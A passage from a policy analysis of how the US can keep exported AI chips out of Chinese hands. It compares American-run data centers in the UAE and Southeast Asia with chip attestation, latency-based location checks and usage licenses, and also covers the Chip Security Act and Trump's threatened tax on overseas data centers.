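| Building and outer security | American company | Local landlord | Local partner, or both companies |
| Chips and access to the racks | American company | American company | Either company, or both |
| Administrator passwords | American company | American company | Both companies may have some |
| Choice of customers | American company | American company | Each company may bring its own |

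An American company that fully operates a data center is responsible for everything from the front gate to the customer accounts, although it may still hire local staff. If it leases space instead, the landlord can enter the building and switch off the power, but should not be able to open the racks or log in to the servers. Joint operation can range from two companies sharing only maintenance work to each being able to create administrator accounts and assign machines to its own customers.

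Microsoft's sites in Khazna's buildings are closest to leased space, but G42 does more there than an ordinary landlord. G42 gave the CSIS visitors a list of its security measures, which covered personnel and cybersecurity as well as the surrounding campus. In April 2024, Microsoft and G42 also signed a binding agreement to meet or exceed US standards on security, export controls and customer checks. It is called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, but the parties are the two companies. Microsoft can use the contract to demand good security from G42, and the US government can press Microsoft. However, Microsoft would have to enforce the contract against a company it partly owns and depends on for buildings.

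In Kenya, Microsoft and G42 planned to operate a regional cloud together, in a data center built by G42 and its partners. Microsoft would still be based in the United States, but it would share more of the work with a foreign company. The United States would have the same assurance as at a fully American-run site only if Microsoft kept control of the racks, the passwords and the choice of customers.

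Plans for the Abu Dhabi campus are also less clear than Lutnick's promise suggests. The U.S. Department of Commerce press release that quotes him describes the campus as "built by G42 and operated in partnership with several US companies". That could mean separate American-run halls, or halls that both sides control.

Patel and colleagues blur this distinction when they argue that diversion is unlikely. The majority of computing power they cite includes chips run by American companies, chips run by closely linked companies such as G42, and chips whose owners rent them to Americans. If Microsoft only rents servers from G42, it can stop paying for them, but it cannot shut them down or prevent G42 from renting them to someone else.

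The government also did not always publicly insist on an American operator. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which announced the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain, did not mention an American company running the sites.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat an American headquarters as proof of control, but a weaker argument against American operators that actually run their sites. Even the critical essay in ChinaTalk accepts that the Gulf agreements would be much safer if Americans controlled the data centers physically and digitally, with security at least as good as at home. To find out whether Americans have that control, BIS would have to ask who can open the racks, who has the administrator passwords and who approves customers. The monthly reports it now requires for Malaysia and four other countries cover the recipient's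 headquarters but none of these details.

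## The case for safeguards in the chips

Even if BIS asked an American company who opens its server racks and who chooses its customers, it would mostly have to take the company's word for the answers. Supporters of safeguards built into chips argue that a company can break a promise for months without anyone noticing, but a government can check a chip's signed response remotely.

The argument comes mainly from researchers at three American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and RAND. In Congress, the sponsors of the Chip Security Act support it. Their bill would require exporters to use some way to detect diversion.

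Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of its chips, help explain why some people want safeguards in the chips. The nonprofit C4ADS linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. Weeks later, on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after being obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

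Huang said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is still investigating. But Huang conceded, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Megaspeed is a foreign buyer, so its case is weaker evidence against a company like Microsoft, which runs its own machines and has much to lose in American courts. Still, the men charged with conspiring to smuggle servers to China include an executive of Super Micro, which is based in California.

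Supporters also doubt that BIS can inspect enough sites. Avellar and Grunewald, writing for IAPS, say the agency has a small budget and outdated technology. They rate both timed location checks and on-site inspections as highly effective, but consider the location checks much less intrusive. These ratings are their own judgments, not results from a trial.

### Attestation

Attestation relies on a pair of matching keys. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that should never leave it, and issues a certificate containing the matching public key. Only the secret key can produce the chip's signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. A check takes four steps:

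1. The verifier, a computer that may be thousands of kilometers away, sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The chip measures its firmware and settings by reducing them to a short digital fingerprint.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key.
4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the certificate is still valid, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved values.

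Without the random number, an owner could record a good response and replay it after altering the firmware or selling the chip.

Nvidia offers this check in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. According to Nvidia, a small program on the server collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to Nvidia's verification service, which returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

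Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers for a quick first check and then request an attestation from a powered-on chip. Passing the attestation check is good evidence that a genuine chip was switched on and running approved firmware. The dummy servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme would have failed it, however convincing their serial-number stickers were.

Attestation also helps protect models. Nvidia first developed it for confidential computing, a mode that shields data from the people who administer the server. A customer can demand an attestation before sending model weights to a chip and withhold the weights if the check fails.

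But a pass does not show where the chip is, who is renting it or what it is computing. Even if every listed chip passes, there could be a second hall full of unlisted chips.

The verifier also needs reliable information from Nvidia about what a good chip looks like. Intel offers a local verifier for Nvidia GPUs, but says it still depends on Nvidia's service for the approved values and the status of certificates. A government that relies on attestation therefore doesn't have to trust the owner as much, but it has to trust Nvidia more, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips, just as Microsoft has one in renting them out.

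Some chips on the market already support attestation. Nvidia's system dates back to Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, according to a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it would not verify the firmware of the A100s, H100s and H200s that Microsoft had in the UAE before September 2025. The H100s and H200s could instead use Nvidia's confidential computing tools for attestation.

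### Location verification

An attestation from a chip in Shenzhen looks the same as one from a chip in Malaysia. A server at a known location can tell them apart by sending a challenge and measuring how long the signed response takes to come back.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time between a server and a chip allows for at most about 100 km of distance between them. If the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 km of the server.

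Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait. The table gives the shortest possible round-trip time between the server and several places, assuming a straight cable and a chip that responds instantly.

| Location of the chip | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip through fiber |
|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | About 25 km | 0.25 milliseconds |
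| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | About 310 km | 3 milliseconds |
| Bangkok, Thailand | About 1,430 km | 14 milliseconds |
| Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island | About 2,000 km | 20 milliseconds |
| Shenzhen, on the Chinese mainland | About 2,600 km | 26 milliseconds |

A chip that passes the 2-millisecond test cannot be in southern China, because the signal alone would take ten times as long from there. The gap leaves room for delays from bends in the cables, network equipment and the time the chip needs to compute its signature. Even if the server accepted any response within 10 milliseconds, the chip could be at most 1,000 km away, still far from China.

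An owner can easily delay a response, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. Speeding up the response is much harder. A smuggler could leave a computer in Johor to receive the challenge, but that computer would not have the chip's secret key, so it would have to forward the challenge to the chip in Hainan and wait for the signature.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private fiber and fast connections to make a chip seem closer than it is. Such connections can eliminate detours but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a straight radio link would cut the minimum delay for a chip in Hainan to about 13 milliseconds, which is still too slow to pass a 10-millisecond test.

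The method works less well close to China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the border, so a chip that responds to a server there within 2 milliseconds could be in China. The method also works less well when the server is far from the chip. If the ordinary network route between Singapore and Bangkok took 25 milliseconds, a server in Singapore could not distinguish a chip in Bangkok from one smuggled to Hainan, so Bangkok would need its own server.

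Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend a dense network of servers near high-risk countries and a registry that links each chip to a declared site. The servers would also need protection, because an intruder could make them record false times.

The researchers cite an earlier IAPS estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from selling its less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

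A timely response proves only that the chip was near the server at that moment. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to rule out Shenzhen, but not to tell which side of the strait between Johor and Singapore a chip is on. The check also does not identify the customer, so 5,000 H100s in Johor would all pass even if a Chinese company were secretly renting them.

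A missing response is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China but may also be broken, switched off or sitting in a warehouse. The check does not work until someone installs the chip and connects it to a network, so it cannot reveal a theft during shipping until the chip is overdue.

### Nvidia's location software

Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype of the technology that worked on H100s, and Nvidia has since developed its own version. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia's version is software that customers install, and that it estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers rather than from GPS. Wccftech reports that it shows which country a chip is operating in.

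Nvidia initially let customers choose whether to use Fleet Intelligence. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Southeast Asian cloud companies now had to enroll in it to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" from outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

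Nvidia's requirement depends on a company's nationality, as BIS's November rule does. A Japanese neocloud in Malaysia will have to install the software, but the announcement does not require an American neocloud there to do so.

Fleet Intelligence is a substantial trial, covering more than 100,000 GPUs, but the UAE alone would receive that many in about ten weeks under the planned quota of 500,000 a year that Patel and colleagues reported. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not given a start date for the new requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for ignoring it.

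More importantly, the evidence still comes through the customer. Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. An owner who wanted to hide a chip could leave it out of the system.

The outside check that supporters want would require chips to send their signed and timed responses to BIS or an independent server, and BIS would need to know which chips should be responding. Nvidia's software makes such a system much easier to build but does not yet provide it.

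### Usage licenses

Attestation and location verification can alert the government to a problem, but the chip keeps working. A usage license would limit how long it works without permission. Ansari describes a design by a researcher named Petrie in which small security circuits inside the chip control parts that it needs in order to run. The cycle would go roughly as follows:

1. **Issue.** A circuit generates a random number. The issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a government agency, signs a license containing that number and an allowance of computing work. The circuit checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer permanently wrote into the chip.
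2. **Expiry.** The allowance shrinks as the chip works.
3. **Renewal.** Before the allowance runs out, the circuit generates a new random number and the owner asks for another license. The issuer can grant or refuse it.
4. **No renewal.** Once the allowance reaches zero, the circuits block the parts they control and the chip stops. A milder design could slow it down instead.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old license. The owner would not need a permanent internet connection, since a technician could carry the license into the building on a memory stick.

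An H100 running at full speed performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations on 16-bit numbers in 30 days. If a license allowed that many operations, it would last 60 days on a chip that was busy half the time, and a chip sitting in a warehouse would use none of it. The owner could not extend the license by setting the date back, because the circuits would count operations rather than days.

If a chip was running, someone must have licensed it recently, but it could still be in the wrong place or have an unlawful user. The issuer could require the chip to pass a location check before each renewal. But a thief who took a chip just after renewal would have the whole allowance left, and the longer the license, the more work a government could get out of a cluster it had seized.

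Engineers can build the circuits in several ways. Petrie's design uses 10,000 of them per chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would account for at most 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Disabling one would leave the others in place, but they would be spread across the chip with no protective enclosure.

Another design puts a single supervising processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, where it checks all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but it could slow the chip down, and Ansari finds no published estimate of how much. RAND researchers suggest a cheaper option, in which engineers could adapt the counters that already record the H100's operations to enforce a limit. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined attacker because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware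 can access them.

None of this is in a product. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that on-chip metering still needed research and development and had no working prototypes. He cites a CNAS estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If companies started at the end of 2026, usage licenses would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Usage licenses are therefore not an alternative to American operators for the data centers now being built in Abu Dhabi and Johor.

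### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, argues that Chinese AI depends heavily on American technology and illicit purchases, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. His committee had concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model.

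The bill would also require chip manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, and would require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

The Chip Security Act does not necessarily require anything new in the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described layperson, quotes the text that the committee passed. That text gives the Commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, but the definition includes physical measures such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The department could satisfy the law by sending auditors to check serial numbers. Rehman objects that regular inspections would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. Supporters of chip safeguards have a broader reason for concern, because the department could comply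 without creating the continuous outside check they want.

By early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, and that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on December 3. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for the last half century, but had not yet released the final text of this one. According to Eastland, the Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which leaves the choice to the Commerce Department.

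Nvidia's public position has changed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. Less than three weeks after that report, Nvidia announced that it would require its own tracking software abroad. It can hardly argue now that location checks are technically impossible, although it can still object to the details of a legal requirement.

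### Back doors and foreign buyers

One objection is that a safeguard under outside control is a back door, a hidden or unwanted way into someone else's machine. Chinese authorities have accused Nvidia of putting back doors and "kill switches" in its chips, which Nvidia denies, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*.

Attestation and location verification do not need a back door, because the chip only has to sign a response. Nvidia has published the source code of the program that Fleet Intelligence installs on servers, and describes it as read-only, meaning it cannot change the server's settings. Customers can check this by reading the code, but they cannot learn from it what is in the chip's firmware.

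The objection is much stronger against usage licenses. An issuer could stop a customer's chips by declining to renew their licenses, even if it had no way to send the chips a command. A thief who stole the issuer's signing key could license every smuggled chip, and an attacker who disabled the issuer's computers could eventually halt data centers around the world. The issuer could divide the key among several institutions and grant licenses long enough to outlast a technical failure, though longer licenses would also give thieves more time to use stolen chips.

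Foreign buyers might respond to safeguards in chips by choosing other suppliers. An Emirati official who wants his country to own and control its AI platforms is unlikely to welcome a chip that needs permission from Washington. But the alternative is often an American operator that owns the chips, holds the passwords and can suspend any customer. If G42 bought chips with location verification instead, it could own and run them and choose its customers within the law, as long as it could show that the chips were still in the UAE. A government concerned about sovereignty may prefer this arrangement.

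Any estimate of how many sales would be lost because of the checks is still a guess. Nvidia's new requirement could provide the first useful evidence by showing whether foreign neoclouds accept the software or look for other chips.

### Broken chips and old chips

Some chips will stop responding only because they have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. At that rate, a building with 50,000 H100s would need about 225 replacements a year, or roughly four a week.

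BIS would notice if 500 chips vanished overnight. A technician who stole two a week would be harder to catch, because the number of chips that stop responding each year would rise only to about 330. To spot the theft, BIS would have to know the building's normal failure rate, and the study is a weak guide because it implies fewer than five replacements a year. It would be better to make the owner account for every chip that stops responding, for instance by returning it to the manufacturer.

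A safeguard based on usage licenses could also break the chip. If each of Petrie's 10,000 circuits had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly refusing a valid license, about 1 percent of chips would contain at least one faulty circuit. That is more than twice the yearly replacement rate in the study. Whether one faulty circuit would disable a whole chip depends on the design, but engineers would have to make the circuits extremely reliable before any cloud company would buy the chips.

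New safeguards also do little about chips already sold. The H100 prototype suggests that manufacturers can add location verification to some existing models through a firmware update, but someone who has smuggled an H100 into China has no reason to install the update. Fleet Intelligence does not support the A100. Usage licenses would mostly require new chips.

Supporters can reply that old chips matter less as AI companies move to faster ones, and that waiting only adds to the number of chips without safeguards. This is a good reason to start early. Meanwhile, an American operator can already keep track of its A100s without Nvidia's help.

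### Physical tampering

No design can completely prevent someone who has a chip in a laboratory from extracting its secret key or disabling the circuits that enforce a license. With the key, a computer in Johor could sign responses in place of a chip in Shenzhen, and the location check would no longer work for that chip.

An attack does more damage if it works on all chips instead of just one. If every chip has its own key, an attacker has to extract each key separately, which could cost more per chip than the chip is worth to an ordinary smuggler. A flaw in the firmware is more dangerous because it could affect every chip of the same model. The manufacturer can fix the flaw with an update, but only on chips whose owners install it.

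Ansari distinguishes commercial attackers from well-resourced groups and from states. A small reseller probably cannot defeat a well-protected chip, but a state laboratory might, and it could spread the cost of developing its method over thousands of stolen chips. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, provided it makes evasion more expensive. This is a reasonable standard for preventing commercial smuggling, but it is less reassuring if the likely attacker is the Chinese government.

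Hardware designed to show signs of tampering is useful only if someone examines it. Avellar and Grunewald take one proposal from earlier research, in which BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time, and staff could check for swapped serial numbers or other signs of tampering before returning it. The embassies would need secure storage and trained people, so the researchers suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

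## Two cases against American-run sites abroad: build at home, or let host countries own the chips

An American-run data center in Abu Dhabi leaves Washington some control over the chips. Critics in the United States think this control is too weak and want the largest clusters kept at home. Critics abroad object to it because a country that rents computing power from American companies could lose access in a dispute with Washington, so they want their own countries to own and run the chips.

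### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On September 14, 2026, President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was "not happy" about Google's plan to build a large data center in Finland, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). At a White House news conference on November 20, he threatened all American companies, saying, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He then said they could build abroad but would pay "a tremendous tax". Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump did not say which companies would pay or when.

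Trump gave both security and economic reasons for keeping data centers in the United States. He predicted that "China will take all of them" if they went abroad, and he believes the most advanced AI must stay in American hands, as Rainey (2026) notes in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*. He also compared data centers to chip factories, whose move abroad he called "very destructive to our country", according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

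Trump did not explain how China would take a data center in Finland, a NATO member and one of the 18 places BIS favored under the AI Diffusion Rule. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) points out that he gave no specific evidence that a ban would prevent Chinese access to advanced computing.

Trump admitted that he had not yet told his officials. Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had not spoken to the president about how the policy would work. Bessent thought Trump wanted to prevent a major transfer of technology overseas, according to NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties*. On November 26, The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) still described a threat rather than a policy.

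Trump would probably need Congress's approval to impose such a tax. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and he named no law that would let him impose the tax alone, according to IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026). A tariff would not apply, because a data center in Finland is not an import. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs.

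Export controls would be an easier tool. BIS could again require a license to export advanced chips to anywhere in the world, then refuse licenses for American sites abroad. But its new rule, which took effect the day before the news conference, favors American companies that build in Malaysia and four other countries.

### The security argument for building at home

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful argument for building at home in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the future of AI. He argued that the clusters for the most powerful future systems should be in the United States or close democratic allies. He worried that a Gulf government could steal model weights or seize a data center, or could gain influence just from having the ability to do so. By his standard, Google could build in Finland, but the Abu Dhabi campus would be a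 mistake.

Some members of Congress objected when Trump announced his Gulf agreements in May 2025. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, warned that nobody had made clear how the Emirati and Saudi governments would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. John Moolenaar, a Republican, said that making such deals before writing a new chip rule left an opening for China.

The size of the planned sites makes these worries more serious. At the density CSIS estimated for Khazna's 100-megawatt building, the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus could hold 2.5 million to 3 million H100s. Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster planned for the campus, would account for 500,000 to 600,000 of them. Newer chips use more power, so the actual number of chips would be lower, but each would do more work. A government that seized a cluster of this size could use it to train its own advanced models.

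The AI Diffusion Rule would have kept any one American company from putting so much computing power in the UAE. Under the rule's 7 percent limit, a company would have needed about 71 gigawatts worldwide to put 5 gigawatts there, assuming its computing power is proportional to its electricity use.

A site in Texas is easier to protect than one in Abu Dhabi. American courts have jurisdiction over the landlord, the guards and the technicians as well as the operator. Federal agents can search the building without a foreign government's permission. The nearest soldiers would defend the site from a foreign power, while soldiers in Abu Dhabi might seize it. Drones like those that struck Amazon's facilities in the UAE are much less likely to reach Texas.

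But building at home does little to reduce some other risks. A thief can copy model weights from Texas over a network, and CSIS's doubts about protecting weights from a nation-state applied to American sites too. A Chinese company could also rent chips in Texas through a front company, just as it could in Johor.

TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* suggests that keeping data centers in the United States could strengthen the chip bans by making it harder for Chinese organizations to rent abroad. This would work only if someone checked the customers of domestic data centers more carefully. BIS's new restriction on rentals applies to chips for overseas data centers, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign users of cloud services. The bill has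 since stalled in the Senate, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026).

Trump's tax could even weaken American control. As he described it, it would fall on American companies that build abroad, not on foreign companies that buy American chips. If Microsoft stopped building in the UAE but Nvidia kept selling to G42, customers there would move to chips that no American company runs. Keeping American companies at home therefore improves security only if the most powerful chips stay at home too. Some local businesses would welcome a pullback by American companies. Ammar Alali, who heads the Saudi cooling company Strataphy, told The National that extending the restrictions to American infrastructure providers would be "fantastic news for us," though he did not expect them to go that far.

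### Power, permits and distance

One of the main objections to building at home is that permits are too hard to get in the United States. Trump's own post about Finland gave this as Google's reason for wanting to go there.

American voters are making data center permits harder to get. By November 20, they had favored limits on data centers in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count cited by IBTimes UK. WFTV reports that about three-quarters of voters in the 2026 midterm elections opposed a new data center in their community. Trump advised communities to bargain for tax breaks, lower utility bills or direct payments instead of rejecting data centers.

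Congress is considering some measures that would help companies build data centers at home and others that would hurt. On November 19, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, which still needed the House's approval. But Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, has drafted a tax on companies' receipts from data center services. His draft would also remove several tax breaks for investment in data centers, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). The law firm doubts the whole package will pass but thinks parts of it could.

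Building abroad can also be difficult. Finnish police are investigating whether Google's subsidiary broke environmental law by clearing more than 250,000 trees at a site in Muhos before completing the required studies, according to ChannelNews' *Enquête pénale en cours contre Google en Finlande*. Google has admitted it fell short of its own standards. Companies that leave the United States to avoid a power shortage may also face one abroad. Data centers in Finland have requested 5 gigawatts of power, more than the country's five nuclear reactors can produce together.

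Microsoft's Brad Smith made a different objection on CBS two days after Trump's news conference. He said most data centers provide cloud services and have to be close to their customers. "You can't support Helsinki from New Jersey," he argued, just as a power plant in New Jersey couldn't supply Helsinki with electricity.

This is more convincing for some services than for others. Helsinki is about 6,600 km from New Jersey, so a round trip through fiber takes at least 66 milliseconds. Someone playing a fast video game might notice that delay, but someone already waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer probably would not. For many AI services, local law is a bigger obstacle than distance. For example, the limits on where M42 can process health data apply however fast the connection is.

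Smith also said there was room to discuss keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States. Microsoft could then run everyday services in Helsinki or Abu Dhabi while the largest training clusters stayed at home. Someone would have to check that operators kept to this division, because chips used to answer customers' questions can also be used to train models.

The compromise might not protect the models, however. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, an operator must copy its weights there, and a thief would gain as much from that copy as from the one in Texas. A company could keep its most valuable model in the United States and let Emirati customers use it over the network. The minimum delay from New York would be about 110 milliseconds, which most chatbot users could tolerate, but M42 still could not send its patients' data to that model.

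### When an American company cuts off a foreign customer

Foreign governments that want their own chips mainly fear losing access to rented ones. Trump's threat gave them another reason to worry, since he made it without warning and it could have stopped construction in a friendly country. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that unpredictable US policy was both a risk and an opportunity for the Gulf. He said companies want their data in particular jurisdictions, partly because of regulation and partly because services can be disrupted.

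Microsoft has cut off foreign customers or their officials for at least three reasons. In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft acknowledged that he no longer had access to its services, but said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

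In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara a few days earlier, but India and the United States had not. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defense ministry, enforcing its own terms of service without an order from any government. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

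None of these customers lost a rented cluster like the one planned for Abu Dhabi. Khan and Nayara lost ordinary office software, and owning AI chips would not have helped them. But the cases show that a foreign customer on good terms with Washington can still lose service because of another government's sanctions or the provider's own rules.

To reassure European customers, Smith promised in April 2025 that Microsoft would go to court to challenge any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. This promise is hard to reconcile with the case for American operators, which depends partly on Microsoft cutting off customers at Washington's request. Microsoft can satisfy both Washington and its European customers if Washington wants to stop a Chinese front company, but not if Washington is in a dispute with the host government.

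### Ownership and independence

Countries that call for national control do not always reject American companies. Two weeks after Nayara got its services back, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi urged Indians to develop their own operating systems, cybersecurity and AI. That December, Microsoft said it would invest $17.5 billion in India from 2026 to 2029, including in more data centers.

A company can promote national control of AI and still rely on American chips. Aleria, based in Abu Dhabi, helps governments and businesses run AI on their own infrastructure and remains committed to Nvidia. Its chief executive, Eric Leandri, told The National that governments should treat AI as critical national infrastructure, but he also said, "The Gulf does not need to recreate the entire global technology ecosystem independently."

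An owner still depends on the United States, but a cutoff would take longer to hurt it. If Washington blocked new chips and spare parts, an Emirati company could keep running the chips it already had. At the 0.45 percent yearly replacement rate found at the American supercomputing center, a cluster of 50,000 H100s would lose about 1,100 in five years, or just over 2 percent. Other equipment would also break, and the chips would fall behind newer models. But the country would have years to find another supplier, whereas a customer renting from Microsoft could lose access to all its computing power within hours.

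Supporters of American operators can reply that most users do not need this protection. An Emirati business that wants to translate documents or write software can rent computing power without buying chips that will soon be out of date. If it loses access, it can switch to another provider, as long as it has kept copies of its data and its software does not depend on one company's cloud. A government could also write a notice period into its contracts.

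Renting is much less suitable for services that must keep working during a dispute with Washington, such as air defense, intelligence analysis or a central bank's computer systems. Switching from Microsoft to Google would not help if the US government had ordered both to stop. Renting is also a poor choice for an institution that might face American sanctions, as Khan's case shows.

A country could own enough chips for its essential services and rent the rest. The hard part would be deciding which services are essential, especially if ministries gradually come to depend on systems they first adopted for convenience.

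### Foreign owners and chip safeguards

People who want national ownership could reasonably accept some chip safeguards and reject others. All of the safeguards would let G42 own its chips, but they would give Washington different powers over those chips if the United States decided to stop cooperating with the UAE.

| Arrangement | What would happen to the UAE's computing power |
|---|---|
| Renting from an American operator | It could stop the same day |
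| Owning chips with location verification | The chips would keep working, but new ones might not arrive |
| Owning chips with usage licenses | The chips would stop or slow down once their allowance ran out |
| Owning chips without safeguards | The chips would keep working, but new ones might not arrive |

Location verification would still let a foreign government track the chips, and a defense ministry that wanted to hide where its computers are might refuse it. But an ordinary cloud company has little reason to object to proving that its chips are in Abu Dhabi if doing so helps it buy more.

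Chip checks may even benefit some Gulf companies by helping them prove that their data centers are safe. In November 2026, the UAE was among nine US partners that pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology. Chiara Spina, a professor at the business school Insead, told The National that the UAE could gain a competitive advantage by investing in data centers that "proved to be extremely safe".

Usage licenses are much harder to reconcile with national control. G42 would own the chips and choose the customers, but with a license for 30 days of full-speed work, a cluster running at half capacity would still need US permission every two months. The UAE could ask for longer licenses or a share in the authority that issues them. Either would make it safer for the UAE to rely on the chips, but harder for the United States to stop a cluster that the UAE had misused.

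## What the security standards demand and what an audit can show

The US government has to verify the security of a data center in Abu Dhabi no matter who runs it. An outsider can do this only with a written standard to check against and access to records, machines and people that the operator controls. BIS published a detailed standard in January 2025 but never enforced it, and the rules that now cover the UAE and Southeast Asia contain no comparable standard.

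### From security plans to minimum requirements

Under its October 2024 program, BIS mostly asked applicants to describe their own security. An applicant had to explain who could enter the building and log in to the machines, how it recorded network activity, how it would investigate an incident and how much computing power each intended use needed, according to the Federal Register. BIS did not publish a minimum for any of this. The four reviewing departments had to approve each application unanimously, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748—End-User Review Committee Procedures*. An approved applicant then received a letter with conditions written for its site.

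BIS announced in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) that it planned to publish the name and location of each approved data center. But the conditions would have been in the approval letter, so Congress or a competitor could have learned that a site had been approved without learning what it had to do.

In the AI Diffusion Rule three months later, BIS set out minimum requirements for every validated data center.

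| Area | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| Building | Have no windows in the main server area, and either run guard patrols around the clock or install perimeter alarms with a 15-minute response time |
| Network | Meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services, and keep logs of how customers used the machines |
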